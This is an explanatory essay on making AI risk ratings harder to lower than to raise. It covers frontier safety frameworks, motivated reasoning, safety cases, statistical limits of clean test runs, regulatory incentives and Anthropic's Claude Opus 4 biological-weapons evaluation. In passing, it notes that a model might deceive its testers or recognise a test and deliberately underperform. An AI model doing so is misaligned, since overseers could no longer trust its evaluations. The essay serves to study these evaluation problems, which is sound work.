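# Asymmetric burdens of justification in AI risk decisions: making risk harder to argue down than up

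## What an asymmetric burden is and why risk tends to be argued down

AI companies test their strongest models for dangerous abilities before release, but the tests are often inconclusive. Suppose a company has trained a new model and nobody is sure whether it could guide a novice through making a known biological weapon. The company could give a small team of evaluators a few weeks to show that the model can do this, and if their results are inconclusive, treat it as safe and release it with ordinary safeguards. Alternatively, the company could be required to show that the model cannot give that help, and to keep strong safeguards on it until it has done so. The model and the test results may be the same in both cases, but remaining doubt favours release in the first and caution in the second, because the burden of proof has moved from the evaluators to the company.

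An asymmetric burden of justification is a rule that requires stronger evidence, more approvals or more explanation to lower a risk rating than to raise it or leave it unchanged. Safety engineers, drug regulators, research ethics boards, accountants and forecasters have long experience with such rules, or with what happens when the burden is reversed. The rule is attractive for AI because the people who rate the risk usually work for the company that gains from a low rating. The drawback is that a rule against missed dangers (treating a dangerous system as safe) will produce more false alarms (treating a safe system as dangerous), which cost money and hold back useful products.

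If the evidence leaves a 30 percent chance that a model has a dangerous ability, a judge who picks the likelier answer will give it a low risk rating, and so will a judge who requires near-certain proof of danger. An asymmetric burden that allows a low rating only when the chance is below 5 percent would keep the rating high. Even an impartial judge might want such a rule, because a missed danger can do far more harm than a false alarm, and the ratio between the two harms determines how strict the rule should be. But much of the interest in the rule comes from the suspicion that the judge is not impartial.

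A rule of this kind has several parts, and weakness in one can undo strictness in the rest. The default is the rating that stands unless someone proves otherwise, so it decides every case in which the tests are inconclusive. The standard of evidence sets how much is needed to change that rating, which could be an afternoon of failed prompts or months of trials with trained biologists. The rule also determines who must meet that standard, and this affects who wants good tests to exist. A company that must prove its model safe has reason to pay for them. If the burden lies on outside evaluators, the company benefits when they have little time and poor access. Finally, somebody has to judge whether the evidence is sufficient, and it matters whether that judge is employed by the party making the argument or is a regulator or an independent board.

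The remaining part is how a rating can come down later. New test results might justify lowering it, and so might new safeguards, if the company concedes that the model has the ability but argues that the danger is now under control. The company can also redefine the dangerous class to exclude the model, which a rule covering only test results doesn't prevent. Established risk management makes such redefinition harder by fixing the order of work. As Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026) describe it in *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*, an organisation first sets its criteria for acceptable risk, then identifies and analyses the risks, and only then compares them with the criteria. They argue that emerging practice at AI companies often fits these older frameworks badly and may undermine them.

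A downgrade is any decision that places a system in a lower risk class, and the term must include a finding that a system has not reached a higher one. These findings attract little notice because no published rating goes down, but they are the most common kind of downgrade. A company typically tests a new model and concludes that it remains below the threshold for a higher class. The finding is a rule-out if the company has evidence that the model lacks the ability that would put it there. A finding based only on tests that failed to reveal the ability is weaker, and it matters a great deal whether the rule treats the two alike.

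### How companies rate their own models

Companies make these ratings under frontier safety frameworks, their own published rules for testing their strongest models and deciding on safeguards. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, introduced the idea in 2023, and at a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies promised to write a framework. The December 2025 version of METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2024) compares the twelve frameworks published by then.

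Under a typical framework, the company identifies a few ways a model could contribute to a catastrophe, most often through biological weapons, cyberattacks or the automation of AI research. For each, it describes a capability threshold, a level of ability at which it promises stronger safeguards. It then tests the model, usually before release and sometimes also during training. If the model has reached the threshold, the company must tighten security around the model's weights (the learned numbers that make it up, which a thief could copy) and add measures against misuse. METR found that nine of the twelve companies also set conditions for halting a release, and eight set conditions for halting development, if the safeguards are not ready.

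The thresholds are described in words, and whether a model meets them depends largely on how people interpret the qualifiers. Anthropic's lower threshold for weapons concerned a model that could "significantly help" people with a basic technical background. OpenAI's concerned "meaningful counterfactual assistance" to novices, measured against the tools available in 2021. Two honest experts could look at the same trial and disagree about whether the help was significant.

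A framework's wording also places the burden, perhaps sometimes unintentionally. Amazon promised safeguards "when evaluations demonstrate" that a model has crossed a threshold. Read literally, that makes the low rating the default and requires proof of danger. Under OpenAI's framework, the burden reverses once a model reaches the level OpenAI calls High, because the company may not deploy it until it has sufficiently reduced the risk. A burden on downgrades would matter most at this threshold, since a company that rates a model below High doesn't have to argue that it has reduced the risk enough. Weak testing will also yield a low rating wherever the threshold sits, and only seven of the twelve frameworks committed to drawing out a model's full abilities during tests.

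The company rates its own model partly for practical reasons. It has the model first, knows best how to get good work out of it, and may not want to give an unreleased product to outsiders. It also does so because the frameworks began as voluntary promises. All twelve companies expressed some intention to set up oversight, whether by boards or by outside parties, but that falls well short of giving someone else the power to refuse approval. Singhal (2026), in *The Conscience Fallacy*, points out that the developer writes the thresholds and also decides what counts as sufficient. Meta committed to proceed only if catastrophic risks were "within acceptable levels", and left itself to decide what was acceptable. Singhal argues that laws requiring companies to publish and follow their frameworks reinforce this arrangement. Singhal's further claim, that the frameworks deliver security rather than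 safety, depends on how one defines the two words, but the point about who sets the standard does not.

A company gains a lot by giving its own model a low risk rating. It can release the model sooner, to more customers and with fewer restrictions, and it avoids the expense of protecting the weights from skilled thieves. Each week of delay hurts more when a rival has launched. Some pressures favor a higher rating, since an accident would damage the company's reputation, many employees worry about the risks, and a high rating can even advertise the product as powerful. But the drawbacks of a high rating are immediate and certain, while the benefits of caution are mostly disasters avoided.

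### Motivated reasoning

Such a company can underrate its models without anyone lying, through motivated reasoning, the habit of weighing evidence more leniently when it supports the conclusion one wants. Psychologists still start from the account in Kunda (1990), *The Case for Motivated Reasoning*, which distinguishes accuracy goals from directional goals. People with an accuracy goal want the right answer and tend to use the methods they think most appropriate, while people with a directional goal want a particular answer and use the memories, rules and methods most likely to produce it. For example, someone who hopes to do well at university may recall past successes more readily than failures, and may build a theory about why their personality suits academic work.

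People who reason this way believe they are being fair. They do not notice that they have searched only part of what they know, or that with a different wish they could have justified the opposite conclusion. Kunda borrowed the phrase "illusion of objectivity" for this. She also insisted that people reach the conclusion they want only if they can assemble a justification that would persuade a dispassionate observer, and that strong contrary arguments often force them to give way. An asymmetric burden adds to this constraint by requiring evidence of a specified kind for a low rating, so fewer justifications for that rating will pass, however sincerely the company holds them.

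Peter Ditto and David Lopez demonstrated the leniency in a 1992 experiment. *Use of Differential Decision Criteria for Preferred and Nonpreferred Conclusions*, on Decision Science News, quotes the psychologist Dan Gilbert's description of it. The researchers told participants that they were being tested for a dangerous enzyme deficiency. Each participant put a drop of saliva on a test strip and waited to see whether it turned green. Some had been told that green meant they had the deficiency, and others that green meant they did not. The strip was ordinary paper and never changed colour, so the result was good news for the first group and bad news for the second. The second group took longer to accept the result and retested more.

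The psychologist Thomas Gilovich wrote in 1991 that people ask "can I believe this?" about a claim they welcome and "must I believe this?" about one they don't. The answer to the first question is usually yes, since some evidence can be found for almost anything. People can nearly always answer no to the second by finding some flaw.

Rechecking only the alarming results can bias a testing programme even if every check is sound. Suppose a company runs twenty tests on a model, and two give a false alarm and two a false reassurance. The company rechecks each alarming result, asking, for example, whether the grader was too generous or the model had seen the questions in training. It finds and corrects both false alarms. Nobody rechecks the reassuring results, so the only errors left make the model look safer than it is. The same thing can happen with a staff survey if only the alarming answers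 get follow-up questions. Under an asymmetric burden, the company would instead recheck the results it was hoping for.

What looks like wishful thinking may be ordinary inference from prior beliefs, an old objection to this line of research that Kunda called the most damaging. A healthy student has some reason to doubt a slip of paper that indicates an illness, and engineers whose last five models were harmless have some reason to doubt a test that indicates the sixth is dangerous. *Known Unknowns in Motivated Reasoning* (Hutmacher, Reichardt and Altenmüller, 2025) still lists how to tell a motivated bias from other kinds among the field's open questions, along with whether money is enough to cause motivated reasoning. Kunda thought that any wish about the outcome was enough. Others hold that such wishes matter only to the extent that they affect a person's identity, though experiments with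 abstract learning tasks have found similar biases where identity seems to play no part.

For AI companies, the doubt about money may not matter much, because staff plausibly have both a financial stake, through shares and salaries, and a stake in seeing themselves as responsible builders of the technology. The objection about prior beliefs is stronger. If the engineers' expectations are well founded, extra scrutiny of an alarming result is good practice, and a rule that forbids a downgrade will cause false alarms. This objection is weaker when abilities change quickly between models, because the record of earlier models is then less informative about the new one. The findings from students with saliva strips also may not carry over to a corporate release decision, which involves many people. Colleagues may catch one another's mistakes, or they may all want the same result.

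### When having to give reasons helps

Experiments on accountability do not favour simply making the company explain itself more as a remedy. Psychologists define accountability as the expectation that one will have to justify a judgment to somebody. Jennifer Lerner and Philip Tetlock reviewed the experiments in 1999, and *Structuring Accountability Systems in Organizations* (Tetlock and Mellers, 2011) drew on that review in advice for American intelligence agencies. In some studies, accountable people gave better-calibrated probabilities and paid more attention to evidence against their own view. In others, they grew defensive, kept investing in failing projects, accepted plausible but faulty arguments, or became indiscriminately cautious.

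An experiment with 325 people helps to explain the spread. Tetlock, Skitka and Boettger (1989), in *Social and Cognitive Strategies for Coping With Accountability*, asked them for their views on four disputed policies, including the death penalty and a freeze on nuclear weapons. Some answered confidentially. Others expected to defend their answers to another participant in a recorded conversation, and either knew nothing of that person's politics or had heard that the person was consistently liberal or consistently conservative. The researchers had some people write down their thoughts before taking a position and others afterwards, then scored those thoughts for how many sides of the question a person saw and how well the person connected them.

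People who knew their listener's politics shifted their stated views towards the listener's. Those who did not know the listener's views, and had not yet taken a position, thought in more complex ways and tried to answer objections in advance. Once people had committed to a position, expecting to answer for it led them to spend most of their effort defending it, so they produced better excuses but did not judge any better. Timing also matters within a single task. Kunda reports that telling people they would have to justify a judgment had no effect if they were told only after seeing the evidence, even though they had not yet made the judgment. In Government Executive (2017), Tetlock said that for accountability to help, people must expect to answer to an audience that they respect and whose views they do not know, and they must not feel pressed to justify what they have already said or done.

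A release decision can easily fail to meet every one of these conditions. The company is already committed by the time it writes its risk assessment, because it has paid for the training run and may have promised customers a date. The staff who write the assessment know what the executives hope to read. A rule that only requires a longer explanation for a low rating could well produce one that is better written but no more accurate. If the experimental findings apply to release decisions, the company should have to state before testing which results would justify a low rating, and then answer to an outside reviewer whose verdict it cannot predict.

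The same research also suggests a problem with strict rules, since an audience known to favour caution encourages conformity as much as one known to favour speed. Tetlock and Mellers describe how intelligence analysts can defend a false alarm as the right mistake, because underestimating an enemy is far worse than overestimating one. Raters who work under an asymmetric burden can use the same defence, and it could excuse careless pessimism. Scoring them on outcomes would expose the carelessness, but people can manipulate outcome measures (managers at the food company Heinz shifted the timing of shipments to show the rising earnings their bonuses depended on), and AI catastrophes are too rare to score anyone by. The remaining option is to oversee the rating process, but that oversight can become a formality.

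### The demand that companies prove safety

In 2023, many people working on model evaluations assumed that evaluators had to find the danger, and that a model was safe to deploy if they found none. A proposal circulated among AI safety researchers that year to reverse this burden and require developers to provide evidence that a model was safe. A government or government-approved body would review the evidence, much as the US Food and Drug Administration reviews evidence from drug companies. The proposal's author put the odds of such a regime being adopted and run well at no better than even.

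Some critics replied that proof of safety is impossible. Nobody knows what such a proof would look like for a large AI model, they argued, so requiring one would amount to banning AI development. In their view, placing the burden on developers makes sense only once some kinds of model are known to be safe and a developer need only show that it has built one of them. Other critics worried that a heavy burden might stop a responsible company from being first and let a careless one get there instead. Some said the drug regulator was a poor example to follow because it has kept good medicines from patients, and that aviation would be a better one. A defender of the drug comparison answered that aviation is the easier case because excess caution there costs money but seldom draws public complaint, while an AI regulator would be attacked from both sides, as the drug regulator is.

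Sympathetic readers responded to the charge that the proposal demanded the impossible by suggesting the phrase "burden of evidence" instead. A developer might, for instance, report how much effort it had put into attacking its own model and that it had found no serious problem. This would not require a mathematical proof, but it is the same kind of evidence that evaluators offered under the old arrangement, so the burden would shift to the developer without raising the standard. The proposer wanted something nearer to proof beyond reasonable doubt, such as an understanding of the model's inner workings good enough to explain its decisions, and admitted that no one could yet supply it. The disagreement was therefore mostly about how high the standard should be, and whether a standard that no current model can meet is a reason to wait or a sign that the rule is wrong.

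Regulators who accept only test results could be asking for the wrong evidence when a model might deceive its testers. Catching a capable deceiver through behavioural tests may be harder than training a model that does not deceive. The proposed solution was for regulators to also accept arguments about how the developer trained the model.

Engineers already have a form for evidence of such mixed kinds. A safety case is a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use in a stated setting. According to Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, the British nuclear industry formally introduced it in 1965, and other industries followed. The author begins with a main claim, for example that releasing a certain model to the public will not help novices make biological weapons. Beneath it come narrower claims: that the model cannot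 supply the hardest steps, or that its safeguards stop people who ask for them. Each needs evidence, and also an argument for why that evidence supports the claim. Since 2024 researchers have drafted such cases for AI, and both Anthropic and Google DeepMind have brought them into their frameworks. (Anthropic's older policy called a similar document an affirmative case.)

Feakins and colleagues, who come from safety engineering, think that AI safety cases leave out the most important part, which is how safety was built into the design. An aircraft engine is safe to fly because of decisions engineers made throughout its design, and the test flights only add to that. The AI drafts tend to rely on tests at the end, so a model counts as safe because its developer could not find anything wrong with it. One draft bases its claim that a system poses no risk of new kinds of cyberattack directly on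 test evidence, with no argument connecting the two. Engineers call a case that merely confirms a decision already made "paper safety", and people have died when safety cases failed in other industries.

A safety case's conclusion is also fixed before anyone starts to write, and Tetlock's participants turned to defending themselves under that same condition. Some AI researchers have therefore suggested that reviewers read the safety case alongside a risk case, an argument that the system is dangerous. Feakins and colleagues are unconvinced, because the UK Ministry of Defence has already considered and rejected risk cases, and because the inventors of risk cases meant them to replace safety cases altogether.

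## How strict the burden should be

A short calculation turns the relative cost of a missed danger and a false alarm into a threshold for holding a model back. Let p be the probability that the model is dangerous, given everything the tests have shown. If the company releases it as safe, the expected cost is p times the cost of a missed danger. If the company restricts it, the expected cost is (1 − p) times the cost of a false alarm, because the restriction is wasted only when the model is in fact safe. Restriction is the cheaper choice when the first figure exceeds the second, which rearranges to:

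p > cost of a false alarm / (cost of a false alarm + cost of a missed danger)

The rule is standard in machine learning, and *Misclassification cost-sensitive ensemble learning* (2020) credits the explanation to the computer scientist Charles Elkan. When the two errors are equally bad, the threshold is 50 percent.

Suppose a false alarm would cost a company 10 million dollars in delayed sales and unnecessary safeguards, and a missed danger would cost the world 1,000 million. Restricting a model then has a lower expected cost than releasing it if the chance that it is dangerous is above 10/1,010, or about 1 percent. At a 30 percent chance, releasing it has an expected cost of 300 million and restricting it only 7 million. At a 0.5 percent chance, releasing it has an expected cost of 5 million and restricting it nearly 10 million, so the company should release it.

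The threshold depends only on the ratio of the two costs. This helps because people may agree that one error is about a hundred times worse than the other without agreeing on either figure. But estimates of the harm from an AI catastrophe can easily differ by a factor of ten or more, and a tenfold higher estimate lowers the threshold almost tenfold. Someone who put the cost of a missed danger at 10,000 million would hold back any model with more than a 0.1 percent chance of being dangerous.

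### Why a low rating takes more evidence

A company usually needs far more testing to bring the estimated risk p below 1 percent than an evaluator needs to push it up. Suppose the company wants to show that its model gives dangerous help in fewer than 1 in 1,000 attempts, and that n independent attempts have all failed to get any. If the true rate is r, the chance of this result is (1 − r)^n. The 95 percent upper bound on r is the rate at which that chance falls to 5 percent, so (1 − r)^n = 0.05. Since ln(1 − r) is close to −r when r is small, taking logarithms gives r ≈ 3/n. The company therefore needs about 3,000 attempts with no dangerous help. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* explains that drug regulators apply the same formula to side effects that no patient in a trial has had, because the absence of a side effect in the trial does not show that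 the drug never causes it.

An evaluator arguing for a high rating may need only one repeatable success. If a tester gets a working answer from the model and can get it again, the model has the ability, no matter how many earlier attempts failed.

A single harmful answer in a test is stronger evidence than a clean run when the danger is rare, but it can be weaker when the danger is common. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, examines how well a test of 520 prompts distinguishes a model that gives harmful answers at some rate from one that does so half as often. If the worse model's rate is 1 in 100, a clean run is 1.4 times as informative as a single harmful answer, because that model should have failed about five times. The single harmful answer becomes the stronger evidence once the rate falls below roughly 1 in 750. The dangers that most concern AI companies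 are probably rarer than that, though nobody has measured their rates well.

The probability that the model is dangerous depends on what people had reason to believe before the tests as well as on the test results, so it is not the same as the upper bound. Suppose a team starts with even odds between a model that never gives dangerous help and one that gives it once in 1,000 attempts. About 4,600 clean trials would bring the probability of the second down to the 1 percent threshold. Kaur calculates that the team needs 9,204 clean trials if the safer model also gives dangerous help, but half as often. If the two rates are 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 20,000, it needs 92,097. The largest of the eight public test suites in Kaur's review has 2,100 prompts.

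Even a rate of 1 in 1,000 may be too high for a widely used product. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) point out in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* that companies test with hundreds or thousands of queries, while models in use answer billions a day. If a model answered a billion queries a day and one in a million were an attempt at misuse, that rate would produce one success a day. To get more from a small test, the researchers, most of whom work at Anthropic, propose measuring how likely each query is to produce the harmful answer, even if it has not yet done so, and extrapolating from the riskiest queries. In their misuse experiments, forecasts for 90,000 queries based on 900 came within a factor of ten of the true risk 86 percent of the time. An error that large matters when the threshold is 1 percent, but such a forecast is much better than no estimate.

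### When clean tests mislead

These calculations hold only if the tests resemble real use. If the prompts that draw out dangerous help are rare in the test set but common among real users, a clean run of any length puts no limit on the rate of harm after release. Three thousand failed attempts by amateurs typing single questions in English reveal little about what a trained chemist could get from the model in a month. Kaur compared two popular sets of test prompts with 9,089 real queries and found that the test prompts resembled one another more than three times as closely as they resembled the queries. But those queries came mostly from ordinary users, so the comparison does not show how much the tests differ from real attacks. According to Kaur, no large public collection of real attacks exists.

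The trials may also be less independent than they look. Test designers often write a few templates and vary the wording, and a model that refuses one version tends to refuse the others. The usual correction divides the number of trials by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of variants per template and ρ is the correlation between their results. With 25 variants and a correlation of only 0.1, the divisor is 3.4. The 3,000 clean trials are then equivalent to about 880 independent ones, and the upper bound rises from 1 in 1,000 to roughly 1 in 290.

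Software engineers have met the same problem in nuclear power. In *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments*, Salako and Zhao (2022) examined a plant's safety-protection system and concluded that assuming tests are independent can make an assessment extremely optimistic. The test inputs may all have been easy, or a fault in the program that generates them may have kept it from producing the inputs that cause failure. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) argues that an assessor needs other evidence to rule out such explanations before relying on a clean record. An AI model might also recognise a test and deliberately do badly.

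Using more discriminating tests can take much less work than running more tests. Suppose an expert red team (people who attack a model to find its weaknesses) would succeed against 90 percent of dangerous models and 10 percent of acceptable ones. If the team fails, the odds that the model is dangerous fall ninefold, which Kaur equates with about 4,400 ordinary prompts at a rate of 1 in 1,000. The whole campaign counts as one trial, even if the team typed hundreds of prompts, because each prompt depended on the last. The company also has to know how often the team would succeed against a dangerous model, which it can learn only by testing the team on a model it knows has the dangerous ability. Kaur notes that companies often build such models but almost never publish the success rate. A rule that puts the burden on the company could require this figure, because without it nobody can tell how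 much the team's failure lowers the odds that the model is dangerous.

### When the company knows more than the judge

The cost-ratio rule leaves out the company's decision to seek approval, which it may make already having a good idea of how good its product is. The economist Aleksey Tetenov thought this could explain why drug regulators demand stronger evidence than the costs of errors alone easily justify. A regulator might use a 1 percent test, which a worthless drug passes one time in 100. Tetenov (2014), in *Statistical Hypothesis Testing and Private Information*, notes that this makes sense on costs alone if a wrongful approval is 99 times as bad as a wrongful refusal. Under one common method that gives larger errors more weight, the ratio has to be 970.

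*An economic theory of statistical testing* (Tetenov, 2016) argues that a strict test discourages companies from submitting products they know to be bad. A company pays for a trial before it learns the result, so it will run one only if the chance of approval times the profit exceeds the cost. A regulator can therefore deter every company that knows its product is bad by keeping the chance of wrongful approval below the cost of the trial divided by the profit.

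Suppose testing a model costs $5 million, releasing it is worth $500 million, and the company privately knows that the model is dangerous. If dangerous models pass 5 percent of the time, the company gains $20 million on average by applying, which is $25 million in expected value minus the cost of testing. If they pass 0.5 percent of the time, it would lose $2.5 million on average, so it doesn't apply. The company breaks even when dangerous models pass 1 percent of the time (5/500).

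This 1 percent matches the earlier threshold only by coincidence. The earlier figure was the probability that a model is dangerous given the test results, whereas this one is the probability that a dangerous model passes. The second calculation leaves out the harm to the public. If release were worth 5,000 million, the test would have to be ten times stricter, even if the model were no more harmful.

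*Principal-Agent Hypothesis Testing* (Bates, Jordan and colleagues, 2022) shows how profits change what gets approved. In its example, a drug trial costs 10 million dollars, and useless drugs pass 5 percent of the time and effective drugs 80 percent. When approval is worth 100 million, a company loses 5 million on average by testing a useless drug, so companies test only effective ones. With the same test and an approval worth 1 billion, a company expects to gain 40 million by testing a useless drug. If useless drugs outnumber effective ones by twenty to one and companies test all of them, 56 percent of the approved drugs are useless.

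In the model's simplified version of American drug regulation, the trials cost 50 million dollars in all. When the regulator requires two successful trials, a placebo is approved about 6 times in 10,000. A company that submits one should expect to lose money even if approval is worth 10 billion, and to profit only if the drug is one of the rare ones that earn around 100 billion. When one success in two trials is enough, as happens in extreme cases, a placebo is approved about 5 percent of the time, and the expected profit is 444 million if approval is worth 10 billion. *Statistical decision theory with economic incentives* (Tetenov, 2017) allows a looser test for ordinary drugs because it assumes more expensive trials and smaller profits. It estimates that a company would break even on an ineffective drug if the chance of approval were about 15 percent for an average drug, but only 2.7 percent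 for the best-selling tenth.

The model rests on several assumptions:

- The company knows whether its product is bad. Tetenov extends the result to companies that are unsure, but only under further conditions. A company that sees a one in ten chance of a hugely profitable success may pay for a trial even when the product would do harm on average.
- The judge announces the rule in advance, keeps to it, and knows both the cost of testing and the profit at stake.
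- The test data are honest.
- The company cares only about expected profit, and has no reputation to lose and no liability for harm. A company that dislikes risk is easier to deter, though Bates and colleagues note that some companies with good products may then stay away too.
- Every attempt costs the full amount. If one attempt loses money on average, so do twenty.

The last assumption fits AI testing badly. The company has already paid to train the model, so only the extra cost of testing can deter it, and it may be able to adjust the model and test again for very little. If another attempt costs 50,000 dollars and release is worth 500 million, the test deters the company only if dangerous models pass less than once in 10,000 attempts. Testing many claims at once raises a similar problem. In *A model of multiple hypothesis testing*, Viviano, Wüthrich and Niehaus find that the standard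 for each claim should be stricter to the extent that research costs don't rise with the number of claims. A company that pays for one round of tests and then presents whichever of ten safety arguments came out best has had ten chances to pass.

A judge who cannot make the test strict enough could charge companies a penalty for failing it. In the example with 5 million in testing costs and a 5 percent chance of wrongful approval, a penalty of 22 million would make the gamble unprofitable. Companies whose safe models failed by bad luck would also have to pay, so some companies with safe models might not apply.

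Complete deterrence may also be too strict. Tetenov shows that it protects a regulator who has no idea how many bad products might be submitted. A regulator who has some idea should accept a looser test, which lets in a few slightly harmful products but approves more good ones. The looser test approaches complete deterrence as bad products come to dominate. They plausibly dominate among drugs and policy ideas, because almost anyone can think of a useless one, but this is much less obvious for the handful of companies that can train a leading AI model. *Strategic Hypothesis Testing* (Hossain, Chen and Chen, 2025) models a regulator who balances both kinds of error, and checks the model against data on drug approvals.

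The more serious difficulty for AI is that this approach needs a judge separate from the applicant. Even with more trials, a company that rates its own model can change the rule after seeing the results, and no outsider sets the chance that a dangerous model will pass.

### Caution that compounds

Environmental regulators have long used strict rules, and some economists think these have done damage. *The Perils of Prudence* (Nichols and Zeckhauser, 1986) examines how American agencies estimated cancer risks from chemicals. The Environmental Protection Agency often assumed that factories ran at full capacity, that people spent their whole lives at the most polluted spot, and that humans were as sensitive as the most sensitive laboratory animals. Each assumption might be defensible as prudence, but the agency multiplied the results together. If a risk is the product of five independent factors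 and assessors set each at twice its expected value, they overstate the risk by a factor of 32.

The effect is just as strong when assessors use percentiles. Suppose the five factors are lognormal, meaning that their logarithms follow a bell curve, and all have the same spread. An assessor sets each at its 95th percentile, which is 1.645 standard deviations above the median on the logarithmic scale. Multiplying the factors adds their logarithms, so the total is 5 × 1.645, or about 8.2, of those standard deviations above its median. But high and low values partly cancel, so the standard deviation of the sum is only √5, or about 2.24, times that of a single factor. The product is therefore 3.68 of its own standard deviations above its median, near the 99.99th percentile. The assessor meant to leave a 1 in 20 chance of underestimating the risk but has left a chance of less than 1 in 8,000.

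An estimate of the harm from an AI model could easily be the product of five factors: how many people would try to misuse it, how many would get past the safeguards, how often the model would then be right, how many of those people could carry out the instructions, and how many people each success would kill. The 3/n upper bound is itself a cautious figure. After 3,000 clean trials it is 1 in 1,000, but someone who had considered every rate equally likely beforehand should expect a rate of about 1 in 3,000. Using the bound as the best estimate triples the estimated harm, even if no caution is added to the other factors.

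Nichols and Zeckhauser argue that the least understood risks are overstated the most, because they leave the most room for pessimistic assumptions. This distorts comparisons between risks, which would still be possible if every risk were overstated to the same degree. If one substance is twice as dangerous as another, but assessors overstate its risk twofold and the other's tenfold, the safer substance will look two and a half times as dangerous. An AI company could make the same mistake and move its security staff from a well-measured danger to a speculative one. Officials who learn that the estimates are always inflated may also begin to discount them, by amounts that nobody records.

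The legal scholar Cass Sunstein makes a broader objection in *Beyond the Precautionary Principle* (2003). He criticises the strong form of the principle, which puts the burden of proof on whoever creates a risk and requires regulation even without evidence that serious harm is likely. Sunstein argues that this principle "leads in no directions at all", because every option, including doing nothing, creates some risk, and applying the principle consistently would forbid them all. For example, holding back a model that finds flaws in software may keep it from attackers, but also from the people who would have repaired those flaws. In *The Paralyzing Principle*, for the Cato Institute, Sunstein describes a weaker version that does not reverse the burden of proof.

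An independent judge can overlook the risks of inaction too. In *Regulating Ambiguous Risks*, Viscusi and Zeckhauser (2015) argue that the American drug regulator gives far too much weight to harm from drugs it approves relative to harm from withholding good ones, partly because it wants to avoid blame. Moving the decision out of the company could therefore replace a leaning towards release with a leaning against it.

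### Applying caution once

A company or regulator can meet much of this criticism by keeping its estimates as accurate as possible and applying all the caution to the decision. Nichols and Zeckhauser recommend a similar approach. If scientists give a 90 percent chance that a chemical causes cancer in 1 person in 100,000 and a 10 percent chance that it does so in 1 in 10,000, they should report both figures and their weighted average, about 2 in 100,000. Policy makers can then decide how much they are willing to pay to reduce that risk. Homeowners show the same kind of caution when they pay 200 dollars to insure against an expected loss of 100, which they can do without believing that the house will burn down.

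A threshold based on how much worse a missed danger is than a false alarm already includes this caution. If evaluators also inflate their estimates, the company applies it twice. Suppose the company restricts any model with more than a 1 percent probability of danger, because it judges a missed danger to be a hundred times as bad as a false alarm. If evaluators report every probability at ten times its real value, the company will restrict models whose real probability is just over 0.1 percent, as if a missed danger were about a thousand times as bad.

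The formula also accounts for Sunstein's objection, because the harm done by holding a model back is part of the cost of a false alarm. If that cost were 200 million dollars rather than 10 million, with the missed danger still at 1,000 million, the threshold would rise from 1 percent to about 17 percent. The strong precautionary principle in effect sets the cost of a false alarm at zero, which lowers the threshold to zero, so no amount of testing could get a model released. Counting these costs does give the company another way to argue for a low rating, which is to exaggerate the benefits of release instead of understating the danger. Someone other than the company should therefore fix the cost ratio before the tests.

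Accurate estimates are harder to get than the recommendation suggests. Nichols and Zeckhauser admitted that at several critical steps nobody could judge the probabilities objectively, and that agencies would have to ask multiple experts for subjective opinions. At an AI company, many of those experts would be employees, whose motivated reasoning may lead them to underestimate the risk. If past estimates show the typical size of that error, a reviewer can add a single published correction, much as some governments add a fixed percentage to the forecast cost of a railway.

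## Anthropic and biological weapons: safeguards because risk could not be ruled out

In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with stronger safeguards than any of its earlier models, although it had not concluded that the model needed them. Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025), models started with baseline safeguards called AI Safety Level 2 (ASL-2). A new model that was notably more capable than the last one the company had fully tested could stay at ASL-2 only if Anthropic made an affirmative case that it was far enough below the capability thresholds. Otherwise, Anthropic had to treat the model as though it had crossed a threshold and apply the stronger ASL-3 safeguards.

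Opus 4 would cross the relevant threshold if it could significantly help someone with, for example, an undergraduate science degree to obtain and use a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon. In principle, Anthropic compared what such a person could do with full access to the model and with only the online resources of 2023, given money and up to a year in the latter case. ASL-3 required deployment measures that would withstand persistent attempts to get dangerous help from the model, and security measures that would stop most attackers from stealing its weights.

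To make the affirmative case, Anthropic had to map the most likely ways of misusing the model and produce strong evidence that the model lacked the necessary skills. Its researchers had to try and fail to draw out those skills from a version without safety training, using the resources of a realistic attacker. They also had to forecast informally how much the results might improve before the next round of tests. Anthropic expected to miss this standard at times, and warned in a footnote to the policy of a possibly long period in which models would not be demonstrably close to the threshold but the company still could not rule out the risk.

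The burden applied only to models that counted as notably more capable, which meant a fourfold increase in effective compute (a measure that combines computing power with better algorithms) or six months of accumulated improvements. Anthropic also kept a lot of discretion over how much evidence was enough. Until October 2024, its policy relied on tests specified in advance. The company dropped them when it introduced the affirmative case, because fixed tests could miss new risks or trigger safeguards too early, and its best tests changed too often for the board to approve each one. Those reasons are reasonable, but the change also let the company see the results before deciding whether they were sufficient.

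### The tests on Claude Opus 4

Anthropic tested Opus 4 alongside a smaller model, Claude Sonnet 4. In one trial, groups of eight to ten people had up to two days to write a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. A control group had only the internet, and the other groups also had one of the models with its safeguards removed. The consultancy Deloitte graded the plans. According to Anthropic's system card for the models, the control group scored 25 percent on average, the Sonnet 4 group 42 percent and the Opus 4 group 63 percent.

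Participants using Opus 4 scored 2.53 times as high as the control group. Anthropic's analysis had put the limit of acceptable risk at 2.8, so the model passed, and every participant's plan still contained a critical failure. Anthropic nevertheless judged the result too close to the limit to rule out the danger. This caution was sensible with groups this small. The control group's average of 25 percent had a reported margin of 13 points either way, and if the true average had been 20 percent, the same Opus 4 score would have meant an uplift of 3.15.

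Other tests gave a mixed picture:

| Test | Anthropic's line | Opus 4 | Sonnet 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uplift in writing a weapons plan | Acceptable up to 2.8×, significant added risk from 5× | 2.53× | 1.70× |
| First long virology task | Danger ruled out below 50%, ruled in above 80% | 83% | 55% |
| Second long virology task | Same | 72% | 63.5% |
| Weapons questions answered better than experts | 27 of 33 | 17 | 17 |

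Deloitte's biosecurity specialists also questioned the models over three days. They found that Opus 4 substantially increased the risk at some steps towards a weapon, though it still made errors that would have stopped many attackers. None of this proved that the model had crossed the threshold. Epoch AI's *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk* asked whether the evaluations supported the decision to activate ASL-3. Under an affirmative-case rule, the evaluations did not have to support that decision, because weak or ambiguous tests are themselves a reason to keep the safeguards on.

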